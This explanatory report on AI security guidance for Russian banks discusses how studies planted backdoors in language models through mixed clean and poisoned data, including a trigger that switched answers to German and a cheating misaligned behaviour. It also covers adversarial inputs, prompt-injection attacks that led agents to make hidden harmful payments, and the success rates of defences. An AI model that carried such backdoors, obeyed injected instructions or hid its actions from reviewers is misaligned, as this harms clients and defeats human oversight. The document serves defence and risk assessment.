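Clean data can also do harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that had little or no effect until they mixed it with clean data. In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists still answered everyone in English.

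Next, they added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. The resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this result, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without ordinary ones led to German answers in at most 4% of cases.

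They found the same effect in three other settings:

| Experiment | What they measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated names of birds | Answers to Michael in the manner of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on simple tasks | Misaligned answers when the trigger is present | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Wrongly labelled images of digits | Other digits misread when they carry the trigger | 9.8% | 60.5% |

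The digits are the closest to credit scoring, because the model there was a small classifier that learned from labelled examples.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model cannot separate their effects and tends to associate the unwanted behaviour with the task. When clean examples of the same task without the trigger are added, the model learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. For example, a lender's poisoned records might all be car loans for 137,411 roubles. A model trained on them may learn to treat all car loans as safe, which the lender would soon notice. Once the lender adds genuine car loans, including some that ended in default, the model can learn to treat only loans for that exact sum as safe.

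The researchers put this into a formula for the strength of the backdoor, *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0, if the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned data, to 1, if it comes from the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples of the same task and to 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, the strength stays at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, it reaches no more than 0.06, even with 100,000 clean ones.

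The experiments broadly agree with the formula. When the researchers replaced all the ordinary number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones to create the backdoor. This is a problem for the Bank of Russia's advice, because a bank with a poisoned set of loans would naturally mix in other loans, which are the most similar data it has.

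The effect does not always occur. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean data weakened the poison, and very heavy dilution eventually weakened it in their own experiments too. Apart from the small digit classifier, they tested only two small language models, with poisoned data they had made themselves. Nobody has shown the effect in a credit-scoring model. A bank should still not assume that dilution is harmless, and it should test the final mixture as well as each data set.

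A bank can also simply discard the suspect data instead of diluting it. If it has 9,000 verified loans and 1,000 suspect ones, it can train on only the verified loans. It loses a tenth of its data, which will rarely make much difference to the model, and avoids any poison in the suspect set. Dilution makes sense only if verified data is very scarce, but then the bank will not have enough of it to dilute the poison much.

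### Periodic retraining

The Bank recommends periodically training the model further on updated, verified data so that it adapts to new threats. It also advises institutions to record each version and protect its integrity.

Further training may weaken a backdoor already in a model. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean data alone. The backdoor faded slowly, and its speed of fading depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training. They compared only three mixtures and could not explain the difference, so a bank cannot calculate how much retraining is enough. Training a new model from scratch on verified data is safer, and for a credit-scoring model it is usually cheap.

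Each round of retraining also gives an attacker a new opportunity, because it brings in records the bank has not used before. To catch a sudden change, the bank can run every new version of the model on the same set of old applications and compare its approvals with the previous version's. A patient attacker could still raise the approval rate for new workers by one percentage point a month without causing alarm. After a year the difference would be 12 points, so the bank should also keep old versions and compare each new one with the version from a year earlier.

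## Attacks on a model in use

An attacker who cannot reach a bank's training data can still send requests to the finished model, often as an ordinary customer. He may want to make the model give wrong answers, overload it, or steal the model or the data behind it. He can usually try many times, so a protection that stops one attempt may fail to stop a later one.

### Small changes that mislead a model

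In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input so that the model makes an error. The Recommendations describe the alteration as specially prepared "noise". Suppose a fraud-detection model adds up points from 40 features of a payment and blocks any payment with 100 points or more. A thief's payment scores 110. He controls 25 of the features, such as the amount and the time, and each small change he makes to one of them lowers the score by half a point. Changing all 25 lowers the score by 12.5 points to 97.5, and the payment goes through, although no single feature looks strange.

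The Bank recommends one or more of three defences, to be built in during training: adversarial training, defensive distillation and ensembles.

*Adversarial training* uses altered inputs with the correct labels. In its strongest form, the developers look for the parameters θ that minimise

average of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here *x* is a payment, *y* its true label and *f_θ* the model. Δ is the set of changes an attacker could make, δ is one of them, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. At each training step, the computer searches for the change that most increases the current model's penalty, then adjusts the model to resist it. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

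The Bank of Russia advises institutions to do no more than include examples of attacks in the training, which a bank could do with a fixed collection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) points out that training against a fixed set of attacks has not protected image models against new ones. Only repeatedly searching for attacks during training has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of change included in the search. A bank should therefore start by listing what a thief can change, such as the sum, and what he can't, such as the age of a stolen account.

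Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, call adversarial training the most effective defence in practice. They also describe a common fault: resistance to attacks on new cases peaks partway through training and then declines, even as results on the training data keep improving. To avoid this, a bank can test the model on separate attacked cases during training and keep the version that performs best. Adversarial training may also make the model less accurate on ordinary payments. For example, a model that learns to ignore the time of a payment because thieves can choose it will miss careless thieves who always steal at night.

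*Ensembles* also help against poisoned data, but their value against altered inputs depends on whether one input can fool several models. Suppose three models vote on each payment and each misses 20% of the altered ones. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misses only about 10%. If the same payments fool all three, the vote still misses 20%, no better than a single model. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) notes that inputs made to fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. The Bank of Russia's advice to use different types of model is therefore sensible, but it does not guarantee independent mistakes.

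### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation has an awkward history. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method has three steps:

1. Developers train a first network, the teacher, in the ordinary way, except that they divide its final scores by a number called the temperature, *T*, before turning them into probabilities.
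2. The teacher assigns probabilities to every training example, such as an 80% chance that a handwritten digit is a 7 and a 20% chance that it is a 1.
3. Developers train a second network to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. When they put it into use, they set the temperature to 1.

The last change explains the apparent success. With two possible answers, the probability of the first is

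p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where *d* is the difference between their scores. At a temperature of 100, the network needs a difference of about 389 to give a probability of 98%. At a temperature of 1, the same difference gives a probability that falls short of 100% by only about 10^(−169). A small change to the input then has almost no effect on the probability. Many attacks work by measuring this effect and moving in the direction that helps most, so they find nothing to follow. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation had reduced the slopes used in attacks by a factor of 10^30.

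The network was no harder to fool, however. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a known attack by dividing the scores by the temperature again before calculating the slopes and making two other small changes. Against a network distilled at a temperature of 100, the original attack succeeded 0.45% of the time. The modified attack made the network misread 96.4% of handwritten digits as a digit of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, although that comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distillation. In a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

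The Bank of Russia recommends a different method under the same name. In the Bank's version, the teacher model is trained on data that includes adversarial examples, which the original method did not need, and the main model then uses the teacher's outputs. This is closer to what researchers now call adversarial distillation, so the 2016 results do not directly show that it fails.

Most of the value of the Bank's version probably comes from the adversarial examples. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites research in which adversarial training provides the protection and distillation passes it on efficiently to a smaller model. In adversarial distillation, the smaller model also trains on altered inputs, a step the Bank does not mention.

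*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that some of the most robust teacher models produced weak student models. Lee and Chung trace this to examples that the student is too small to learn robustly. In their image tests, the smallest network had almost 9,000 such examples and the largest about 1,500. If the teacher is confident about these examples, the student memorises irrelevant details to match the teacher's answers and becomes easier to fool, whereas an unsure teacher does less harm.

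These experiments used images, so the figures may differ for payments. Still, a bank whose fraud model is small enough to train directly has little reason to add a teacher model. Distillation makes more sense when the bank has a large, well-protected model that is too slow to score payments.

### Prompt injection

A language model takes instructions as well as data, so an attacker can give it instructions too. The Bank distinguishes *direct* injection, in which the attacker sends the instructions to the model himself, from *indirect* injection, in which they come through outside sources such as websites and files.

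The Bank of Russia defines indirect injection as a request that makes the model consult a source an attacker may control. This is slightly misleading because the request itself can be innocent. For example, an accountant may ask an assistant to summarise an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction. A filter that checks only the accountant's request will miss the instruction, so a bank has to check the invoice and everything else the model reads.

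*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which people typed commands into fields meant for names or addresses. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of the command before adding the user's text. This solution does not work for language models because ordinary language has no grammar that separates an instruction from a quotation of one.

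Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get harmful answers from a model. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

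| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special marks show the model which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The model trains on examples of injection | 96% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model looks for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 71% |
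| MELON | The system runs twice, the second time without the user's request, and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first two defences had limited the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a selected set of tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

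*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks than earlier research. With one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the best adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. With another small model, the gap was 11.5 points. Even the lower success rates are too high for a system that can access clients' accounts.

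Large commercial models resist injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so the task was easier than most real attacks.

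A low success rate per attempt is only moderately reassuring, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If those attempts had been independent, the rate for a hundred would have been 99%. Real attempts are not quite independent, and in these tests some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others.

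An attack's chance of success depends as much on where a model is used as on the model itself. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which show that none of 200 attack attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A bank that reads only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that works through web pages.

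Resistance has improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, reports the company's best result so far on an external test of indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection well but was weaker against attacks through tools and outside content. For a bank, weakness to indirect attacks is more serious than weakness to direct ones, because an assistant that reads clients' letters and invoices is constantly exposed to text from strangers.

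### Filters and penetration tests

The Bank recommends that institutions check inputs and outputs for unwanted words, special characters, malicious injections and protected information, and remove any they find. It leaves the details to each institution. The evidence favours checking outputs, provided the institution knows exactly what it is looking for.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, placed three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a second language model failed in round 39, ten rounds sooner than a plain instruction never to reveal credentials. The most durable defence that relied on a model lasted until round 277. A simple program that blocked any reply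 containing text from the instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attempts.

This last result is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted leaks by searching replies for the exact secret values, and the filter searched for nearly the same thing. A secret written in another form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and promotes its own product in the paper.

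The principle is still useful. A bank can use ordinary software to check that a chatbot's reply contains no account numbers other than the logged-in client's. Nothing a user types to the chatbot can change this check. But the software cannot check whether the chatbot's advice is true, because there is no fixed list of false statements to search for.

Weaker filters can still reduce the damage. When Deep and colleagues used every defence except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts produced a leak, but none revealed a secret. Filters also stop careless attackers, but they block some honest customers. A customer who writes "ignore my previous message, I sent the wrong amount" might well set off a filter that looks for suspicious phrases.

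Penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack the system, shows whether such protections work together. The Bank advises testers to use the attack methods in Chapter 3. But its table of threats lists penetration testing as a measure against prompt injection and not against adversarial attacks, so an institution that follows the table row by row could leave its fraud model without a penetration test.

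The Bank also recommends "red team" exercises, which it defines as simulated attacks that follow scenarios set in advance. Real attackers do not follow set scenarios, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed tests with fixed attacks. A bank would learn more by telling its testers how the defences work and letting them change their approach after each failed attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such adaptive testing as limited in scope for defences of agents that use web pages.

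The number of attempts also matters. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, because a system with that rate would withstand all 100 about 5% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts against that system would succeed about 30 times.

### Overloading the model

Fuzzing can reveal a model's weak points and can also make it stop working. A sponge attack uses inputs that take unusually long to process. The Bank mainly recommends countering both by limiting the total number, frequency and size of requests.

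Suppose a bank's chatbot can answer 6,000 ordinary questions a minute, and honest customers ask 3,600 a minute. The bank limits each customer to ten questions a minute. An attacker with enough accounts can still stop the service while obeying the limit.

| Accounts the attacker holds | His requests a minute | Total demand as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 77% |
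| 240 | 2,400 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 227% |

If each account were limited to two questions a minute, an attacker would need 1,200 accounts instead of 240 to fill the spare capacity. But honest customers who asked three questions within a minute would have to wait.

A limit on total requests protects the server but not the customers. In the last row, the server answers only 6,000 of 13,600 requests. If it chooses at random, 56% of requests from honest customers go unanswered. The bank could protect them better by reserving capacity for long-standing customers, or by applying one limit to all accounts that use the same device. A gang can get around the second rule with more devices, but that costs money.

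Sponge attacks weaken the per-user limit further. If each of the attacker's requests takes 50 times as much work as an ordinary one, five accounts can use up the spare capacity. The Bank of Russia's limit on request size would stop very long requests, but a short request can also lead to a very long answer. A bank should therefore also limit the length of answers and the time spent on each one. If it measures the work and limits each customer to the equivalent of ten ordinary answers a minute, the attacker again needs 240 accounts.

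Request limits mainly slow fuzzing down. An attacker with one account can make 14,400 requests a day, and one with 240 accounts can make almost 3.5 million. The bank can also fuzz the model before release, with no limit on requests, and correct the weak points it finds.

The Bank lists request limits as a defence against overload, adversarial attacks and theft of training data, but not against prompt injection. The omission is odd because repeated attempts make prompt injection much more likely to succeed.

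### Stealing data and copying models

An attacker can steal training data by breaking into where a bank stores it or by intercepting it in transit. The attacker may also be able to reconstruct the data from the model's answers, which the Bank of Russia calls model inversion.

For example, a small lender might show a partner shop the default rate among new workers. Five out of ten have defaulted, so the shop sees 50%. The lender then adds a borrower the shop referred, and the rate rises to 54.5%. The shop knows this person defaulted, because the rate would otherwise have fallen to 45.5%. Larger models reveal much less about each person, but a language model may repeat unusual passages from its training text.

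An attacker can also copy the model by collecting its answers to many inputs and training his own model to give the same ones. If a scoring model multiplies 30 inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant, an attacker who sees the exact scores can in principle calculate the whole model from 31 well-chosen applications. If a more complex model takes 100,000 answers to copy, at ten requests a minute per account he needs about a week with one account and 42 minutes with 240. He learns much less from each answer if the bank shows only an approval or refusal, but the Bank of Russia does not list less detailed answers among its measures.

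A copy of the model is valuable to a competitor and even more valuable to a fraudster. The fraudster can test unlimited payments on the copy without leaving a trace at the bank, find one that fools it, and then try that payment on the original.

### What the privacy measures cost

The Bank recommends six kinds of protection for data, but says little about what they cost in accuracy or speed.

| Measure | Main cost | What it does not prevent |
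|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation and masking | Accuracy, if useful detail disappears | Identification from an unusual combination of facts |
| Encryption | Usually a very small delay | Theft through the model's answers |
| Confidential computing | A modest delay with protected hardware, a very long one with some cryptographic methods | Theft through the model's answers |
| Federated learning | Time to exchange updates; sometimes accuracy | Leaks through the updates |
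| Digital marks | Very little speed or accuracy | The theft itself |
| Secure erasure | No slowdown in use, but the bank cannot retrain on the erased data | Leaks of what the model has already learned |

**Anonymisation.** A bank might replace exact incomes with broad bands so that nobody can identify a client. Suppose 500 applicants at the lower end of one band default at a rate of 14%, and 500 at the upper end at a rate of 6%. As in the earlier lending example, the bank earns 8,000 roubles on a repaid loan and loses 60,000 on a default. With exact incomes, it lends only to the second group and earns 1.96 million roubles. With the band alone, it sees an average default rate of 10%, lends to everyone and earns 1.2 million, which is 760,000 roubles less.

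*Differential privacy* addresses the leak to the partner shop more directly, but the Bank does not name it. It adds random noise so that changing one client's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With an ε of 0.5, a standard method adds an error of about 2.8 to a count of defaults. This shifts the default rate by about 28 percentage points in a group of ten borrowers, which makes it useless, but by only about 0.03 points in a group of 10,000. Large banks can therefore use this protection more easily than small ones.

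**Encryption.** The Bank recommends encrypting data sent outside the institution's controlled area, as well as the model's inputs and outputs. It lists encrypting inputs and outputs as a measure against adversarial attacks. This stops someone from altering a payment on its way to the model, but it does not stop a customer from sending a misleading payment, since the system will decrypt that payment like any other.

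Institutions choose their own algorithms for encrypting data they send outside. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithms. A bank would be wise to keep a list of where it uses each algorithm, so it can replace one quickly.

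**Confidential computing** protects data while a bank trains a model on another company's computers. One approach uses hardware that hides the data from the machine's owner. Another splits each number into random parts held by different companies. A bank with 120 fraud cases could send 500 to one company and −380 to another, and a second bank with 80 cases could send them −210 and 290. The companies' totals are 290 and −90, which add up to 200, but neither company alone learns either bank's figure. Adding hidden numbers is quick, but multiplying them requires the companies to exchange messages, and training can involve billions of multiplications.

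**Federated learning.** Several banks train a shared model, each on its own computers, and exchange only the changes to its parameters. The Bank of Russia credits this method with keeping data confidential because no data goes to a third party. That is too optimistic. In a simple scoring model, one borrower changes each weight in proportion to

(p − y) × x,

where *p* is the predicted probability of default, *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and *x* is the input. The constant changes in proportion to p − y alone. If the change is −0.8 for the constant and −64 for income in thousands of roubles, dividing one by the other gives an income of 80,000. An update averaged over a thousand borrowers reveals far less, so banks should not send updates based on a few records.

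Exchanging updates for a small scoring model takes very little data. For a language model with eight billion parameters, each full update is about 16 gigabytes, so 100 rounds add up to about 1.6 terabytes. Accuracy can also suffer if the banks have very different clients. The method is still a natural choice for the joint training platforms that the Bank of Russia promised in May 2026.

A bank can digitally mark a data set by adding a few invented client records, with different ones in each supplier's copy. If one of these records later turns up for sale, the bank knows which copy leaked. Twenty such records among 100,000 will barely affect a model's training.

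Secure erasure prevents anyone from recovering old training data from a disk. But it can hinder an investigation into data poisoning, because staff can no longer check the records the model learned from. A bank could keep the data encrypted for a fixed period, then destroy every copy of the key.

### Logs and monitoring

The Bank recommends logging every request and answer, with the time, the user, the type of data, how long processing took and whether it succeeded. It also advises institutions to monitor the model's performance, the quality of its data, its behaviour and any shift in its inputs and outputs.

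Logging and monitoring are most useful against an attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts. None of the 240 accounts exceeds its limit, but the log may show that they all became active on the same evening and asked similar questions. Unusually long processing times can reveal a sponge attack. The Bank's table doesn't list logging or monitoring in its row on adversarial attacks, though a log would show a series of almost identical payments.

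If a gang makes 100 test payments among a million legitimate ones, the average and overall distribution hardly change. Monitoring them will detect a large change, but to find a small gang the bank has to compare groups of related accounts.

The suggested log also omits the outside documents a language model has read and the actions it has taken. If a hidden instruction in an invoice caused a transfer, investigators might find only an innocent request from the accountant and a harmless summary in the log. The Bank calls its list approximate, so institutions can add documents and actions to it. They will also have to protect the log, since it contains clients' questions and the model's answers in one place.

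### Agents that can move money

An AI agent plans and carries out actions, such as paying an invoice. The Bank mentions agents twice in the Recommendations, both times as items to list, along with plugins and interfaces, in an inventory of open-source models and components. It does not advise institutions on what an agent should be allowed to do.

The danger to payments is practical, and researchers are testing it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe continued through 2026, and its scenarios include unintended financial transactions.

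Several of the Bank of Russia's general measures would help. Human validation could catch some wrong payments, provided a bank has rated the risk as high. An emergency stop limits the damage once somebody notices it. Minimal access rights would help if the bank applies them to the agent itself. Limits on the number of requests would help less, because one request can send a very large sum.

The Bank's recommendations do not include a fixed limit on the agent's actions, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, every action must pass through such a control, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Even if the agent accepts a fraudulent invoice, the software will still block a payment that breaks the rules.

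If an agent receives 500 fraudulent invoices a year and pays 2% of them, at 300,000 roubles each, the loss is 3 million roubles. Software that limits each payment to a new recipient to 20,000 roubles would reduce the loss to at most 200,000. The bank would also need to limit the daily total, or a fraudster could split a large sum into many small payments. If the agent could pay only recipients whom an employee had approved, these invoices would cost nothing, though a dishonest approved supplier could still get paid twice.

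The evidence for outside controls is promising but limited. Progent's developers reported that their system, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules, cut the success rate of injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on a standard test. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model and found a reduction from 25.8% to 4.2%. The one attack they adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they warn that a stronger one might do better.

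An agent protected by CaMeL, another such system, completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and processed almost three times as much text. For payments, this trade-off is probably worthwhile, because an employee can complete a task that the agent could not, but a stolen transfer may be impossible to recover.

The rules also have to come from a trustworthy source. In Progent, a language model can write them, which gives an attacker another target. A bank would do better to have employees set payment limits and approve any change. For payments above the limit, the employee should see the original invoice and the recipient's details, not just the agent's summary. In the competition, successful attackers usually had to make the agent hide its actions, and a manipulated agent could mislead the reviewer in the same way.

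## Internal rules, outside suppliers and open-source models

In Chapter 4 of the Recommendations, the Bank of Russia advises each institution to adopt a security policy for AI, either as a separate document or within its general security rules. In the Bank's 2025 market survey, 66% of the 91 institutions that used or were piloting AI had no special rules for managing AI risks, according to its consultation paper of November 2025. Among the systemically important banks, the share was 25%.

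### The responsible deputy head

The Bank recommends that the deputy head in charge of information security draw up the policy and supervise it. This post comes from Presidential Decree 250 of May 2022, which is binding and required state bodies, systemically important companies, operators of critical information infrastructure and several other kinds of organisation to put a deputy head in charge of security. The government set out the duties of the post two months later in Government Decree 1272.

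Under that decree, the deputy reports directly to the head of the organisation, sits on its collective governing bodies and runs the security department. All employees must follow the deputy's instructions on security. The deputy needs a degree in information security, or a degree in another subject plus a retraining course.

The deputy must also approve the technical specifications and other basic documents for digital projects. This is probably the deputy's most useful power over AI, because it allows the deputy to object to a chatbot before the bank buys it. The decree lists many things the deputy must know, including attackers' current methods, but as issued in 2022 it does not mention AI. A deputy whose experience is in network security may be unable to tell a good test for poisoned data from a bad one. The bank's data scientists can help, but they may have built the model and want it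 to be used.

The Bank of Russia's announcement makes the deputy responsible for both the threat models and the policy, but paragraph 4.2 of the Recommendations covers only the policy. Giving both to the same person makes sense, since the policy should address the threats the institution has found.

It is less sensible for the deputy to both write the rules and judge whether they work. The Bank of Russia advises institutions to set up procedures for auditing the policy and reporting violations to their governing bodies, but it does not advise that the auditors be independent of the deputy. A bank could assign the audits to its internal audit department. The head of the bank has good reason to want this, because Decree 250 makes heads of organisations personally responsible for security.

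Decree 1272 may also give the Bank's voluntary advice some legal force. On request, the deputy must give FSTEC and the Federal Security Service (FSB) reliable information about the results of the organisation's security policy, and is liable for failing in these duties. If a bank adds AI to that policy, the two agencies can presumably ask about it. A cautious deputy might therefore prefer a short, vague AI policy to a detailed one that the bank could fail to follow.

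### The 18 points of the policy

Appendix 5 of the Recommendations lists 18 points for the policy.

| Purpose | Points |
|---|---|
| Security aims | Integrity, confidentiality, availability, resilience and explainability (1) |
| Access and information | Minimal access rights (2); minimal personal data (3); public AI services (10); publishing less about the institution's models (14) |
| Development | Secure development (4); compliance with standards (7); marking of AI output (13) |
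| Staff | Training (5); powers and roles (6); responsibility for violations (9) |
| Outside models | Requirements for open-source models (11); risk assessment and a register of them (12); trust in suppliers (17) |
| Incidents | Recording and response (15); recovery and emergency shutdown (16) |
| Review | Monitoring and audit (8); periodic revision (18) |

Most of the points are instructions to write a rule, and the institution has to decide what the rule should be.

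The Bank of Russia advises institutions to set requirements for using publicly available AI services, but does not suggest any. A workable rule might let employees enter material that is already public, such as a list of fees, but not client data or program code. A complete ban is easier to write but hard to enforce, because employees can photograph their screens and use a chatbot on their own phones. They have less reason to do so if the institution provides an approved assistant that is nearly as good.

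In the Bank's survey, 55% of responding institutions already restricted certain kinds of AI or certain models, and another 21% expected to. The Bank attributed this mainly to legal risk and the need to process banking, insurance or medical secrets, which may lead some of these institutions to forbid cloud services or foreign models.

**Personal data.** The principle of minimal personal data means developers have to justify each item they use. For example, if a scoring model uses 60 facts about each borrower but ranks borrowers just as well without 25 of them, the bank should remove those 25, since they don't improve the ranking and a thief could still steal them.

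The Bank of Russia includes red-team tests, which are simulated attacks, under resilience. This makes them a standing part of the policy, though the Bank of Russia does not suggest how often to hold them. The tests can cover staff as well as software. For example, testers might get a chatbot to reveal another client's balance on a Friday evening. The bank would learn whether anyone noticed before Monday and whether the employee on duty knew who could switch the chatbot off. The Bank of Russia's definition mentions attacks on critical systems, but a bank should also test minor systems connected to them, since an attacker may start there.

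The Bank of Russia advises institutions to minimise what they reveal about their models in code repositories, conference materials and articles. This matters most when an institution uses a model that anyone can download, because an attacker who knows which model it is can practise on a copy. Withholding this information makes an attack harder, though the attacker may still identify the model from its answers.

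This advice can conflict with the Bank of Russia's Code of Ethics, which recommends that institutions share experience and develop best practices together. Institutions can follow both if they publish their methods and keep the details of their own systems private, though the two are not always easy to tell apart. In a company notice in Kommersant in October 2026, Alfa-Bank described a system that checks clients' requests and the AI's answers. The first stage catches obvious violations, and the second uses trained models for harder cases. Other banks can learn from this description without it showing an attacker more than that crude attempts will probably fail. The name of the model behind the chatbot or the exact rules of the first stage would have helped an attacker much more.

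The Bank advises institutions to record AI incidents and respond to them. In the survey, more than 75% of institutions using or piloting AI thought they had close to zero incidents, and 41% kept no record of them. A few counted thousands. These answers can all be honest, because institutions may define incidents differently. If a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day and makes a false statement in 0.3% of them, a bank that counts every false statement will record almost 11,000 incidents a year, while one that counts only successful attacks may record none. The policy should therefore define an incident, and it would help to count errors and attacks separately.

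The policy should also provide for a recovery plan and set out what staff do in an emergency, including how they stop the AI. If an assistant answers 2,000 questions an hour and the call centre can take over only 500 of them, stopping it leaves 1,500 clients an hour without an answer. An employee who has to make that decision alone at night will probably wait for a manager. The plan can specify in advance when to stop the assistant, for example by requiring an immediate stop if it reveals another client's data, but not if it gives a single wrong answer about a fee.

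The Bank of Russia recommends reviewing the policy, risks, threats and protections periodically but does not say how often. A bank could review them every year and whenever it changes supplier or gives an AI system a new power.

### Judging a supplier

Few institutions rely entirely on their own models. In the Bank's survey, 37% used only third-party models and 59% combined in-house development with outside solutions. Only 13% rated dependence on AI suppliers as a high risk.

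In Chapter 5 of the Recommendations, the Bank refers institutions to its 2018 standard on outsourcing and a 2020 national standard on trust in AI systems. It advises each institution to write its own method for judging how far it can trust the security of outside data, models and open-source components. It lists 14 factors to consider but gives no weights or pass mark.

Counting how many of the 14 factors a supplier meets would be a poor method, because a supplier could meet twelve and fail the one that matters most for a particular task. One factor, whether the institution has done its own risk assessment, depends on the institution rather than the supplier. Others overlap, such as evidence that the supplier follows a secure development process and a certificate for that process.

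*Conformity assessment* shows that the servers and networks holding the model or data meet Russian security requirements. Meeting these requirements makes theft and tampering less likely while the model is on them. The assessment doesn't show that the model itself is sound, because it may have been faulty when the supplier installed it.

*Bug bounty participation* means that the supplier pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses. In its announcement, the Bank of Russia gave this as an example of a way to increase trust in a model. It shows that the supplier is willing to hear about faults, but the chance of finding them depends on how many people look. If each person has a 5% chance of finding a certain weakness, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 87% with 40 people and only 10% with two. A bank should ask how many people took part, how quickly the supplier fixed what they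 found, and whether the programme covers the model's behaviour or just the website around it.

*Audit and penetration-test reports* are stronger evidence because somebody has examined the system, but they apply only to one version on one date. If a supplier updates its model every two weeks and commissions one test a year, 25 of 26 versions go untested. The supplier also chooses and pays the testers, and may have excluded the weakest part of the system from the test. The bank should ask which version was tested, what was left out and which faults remain. The Bank of Russia also lists licence audits, which can help avoid legal disputes but prove little about security.

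A *software inventory* lists the components of a product. The Bank of Russia's term, "software specification", most likely means such a list. When researchers find a dangerous fault in a software library, a bank with an inventory from each supplier can look up within minutes which suppliers use it, instead of writing to all of them and waiting for replies. The inventory goes out of date when the product is next updated, and it doesn't cover what the model has learned.

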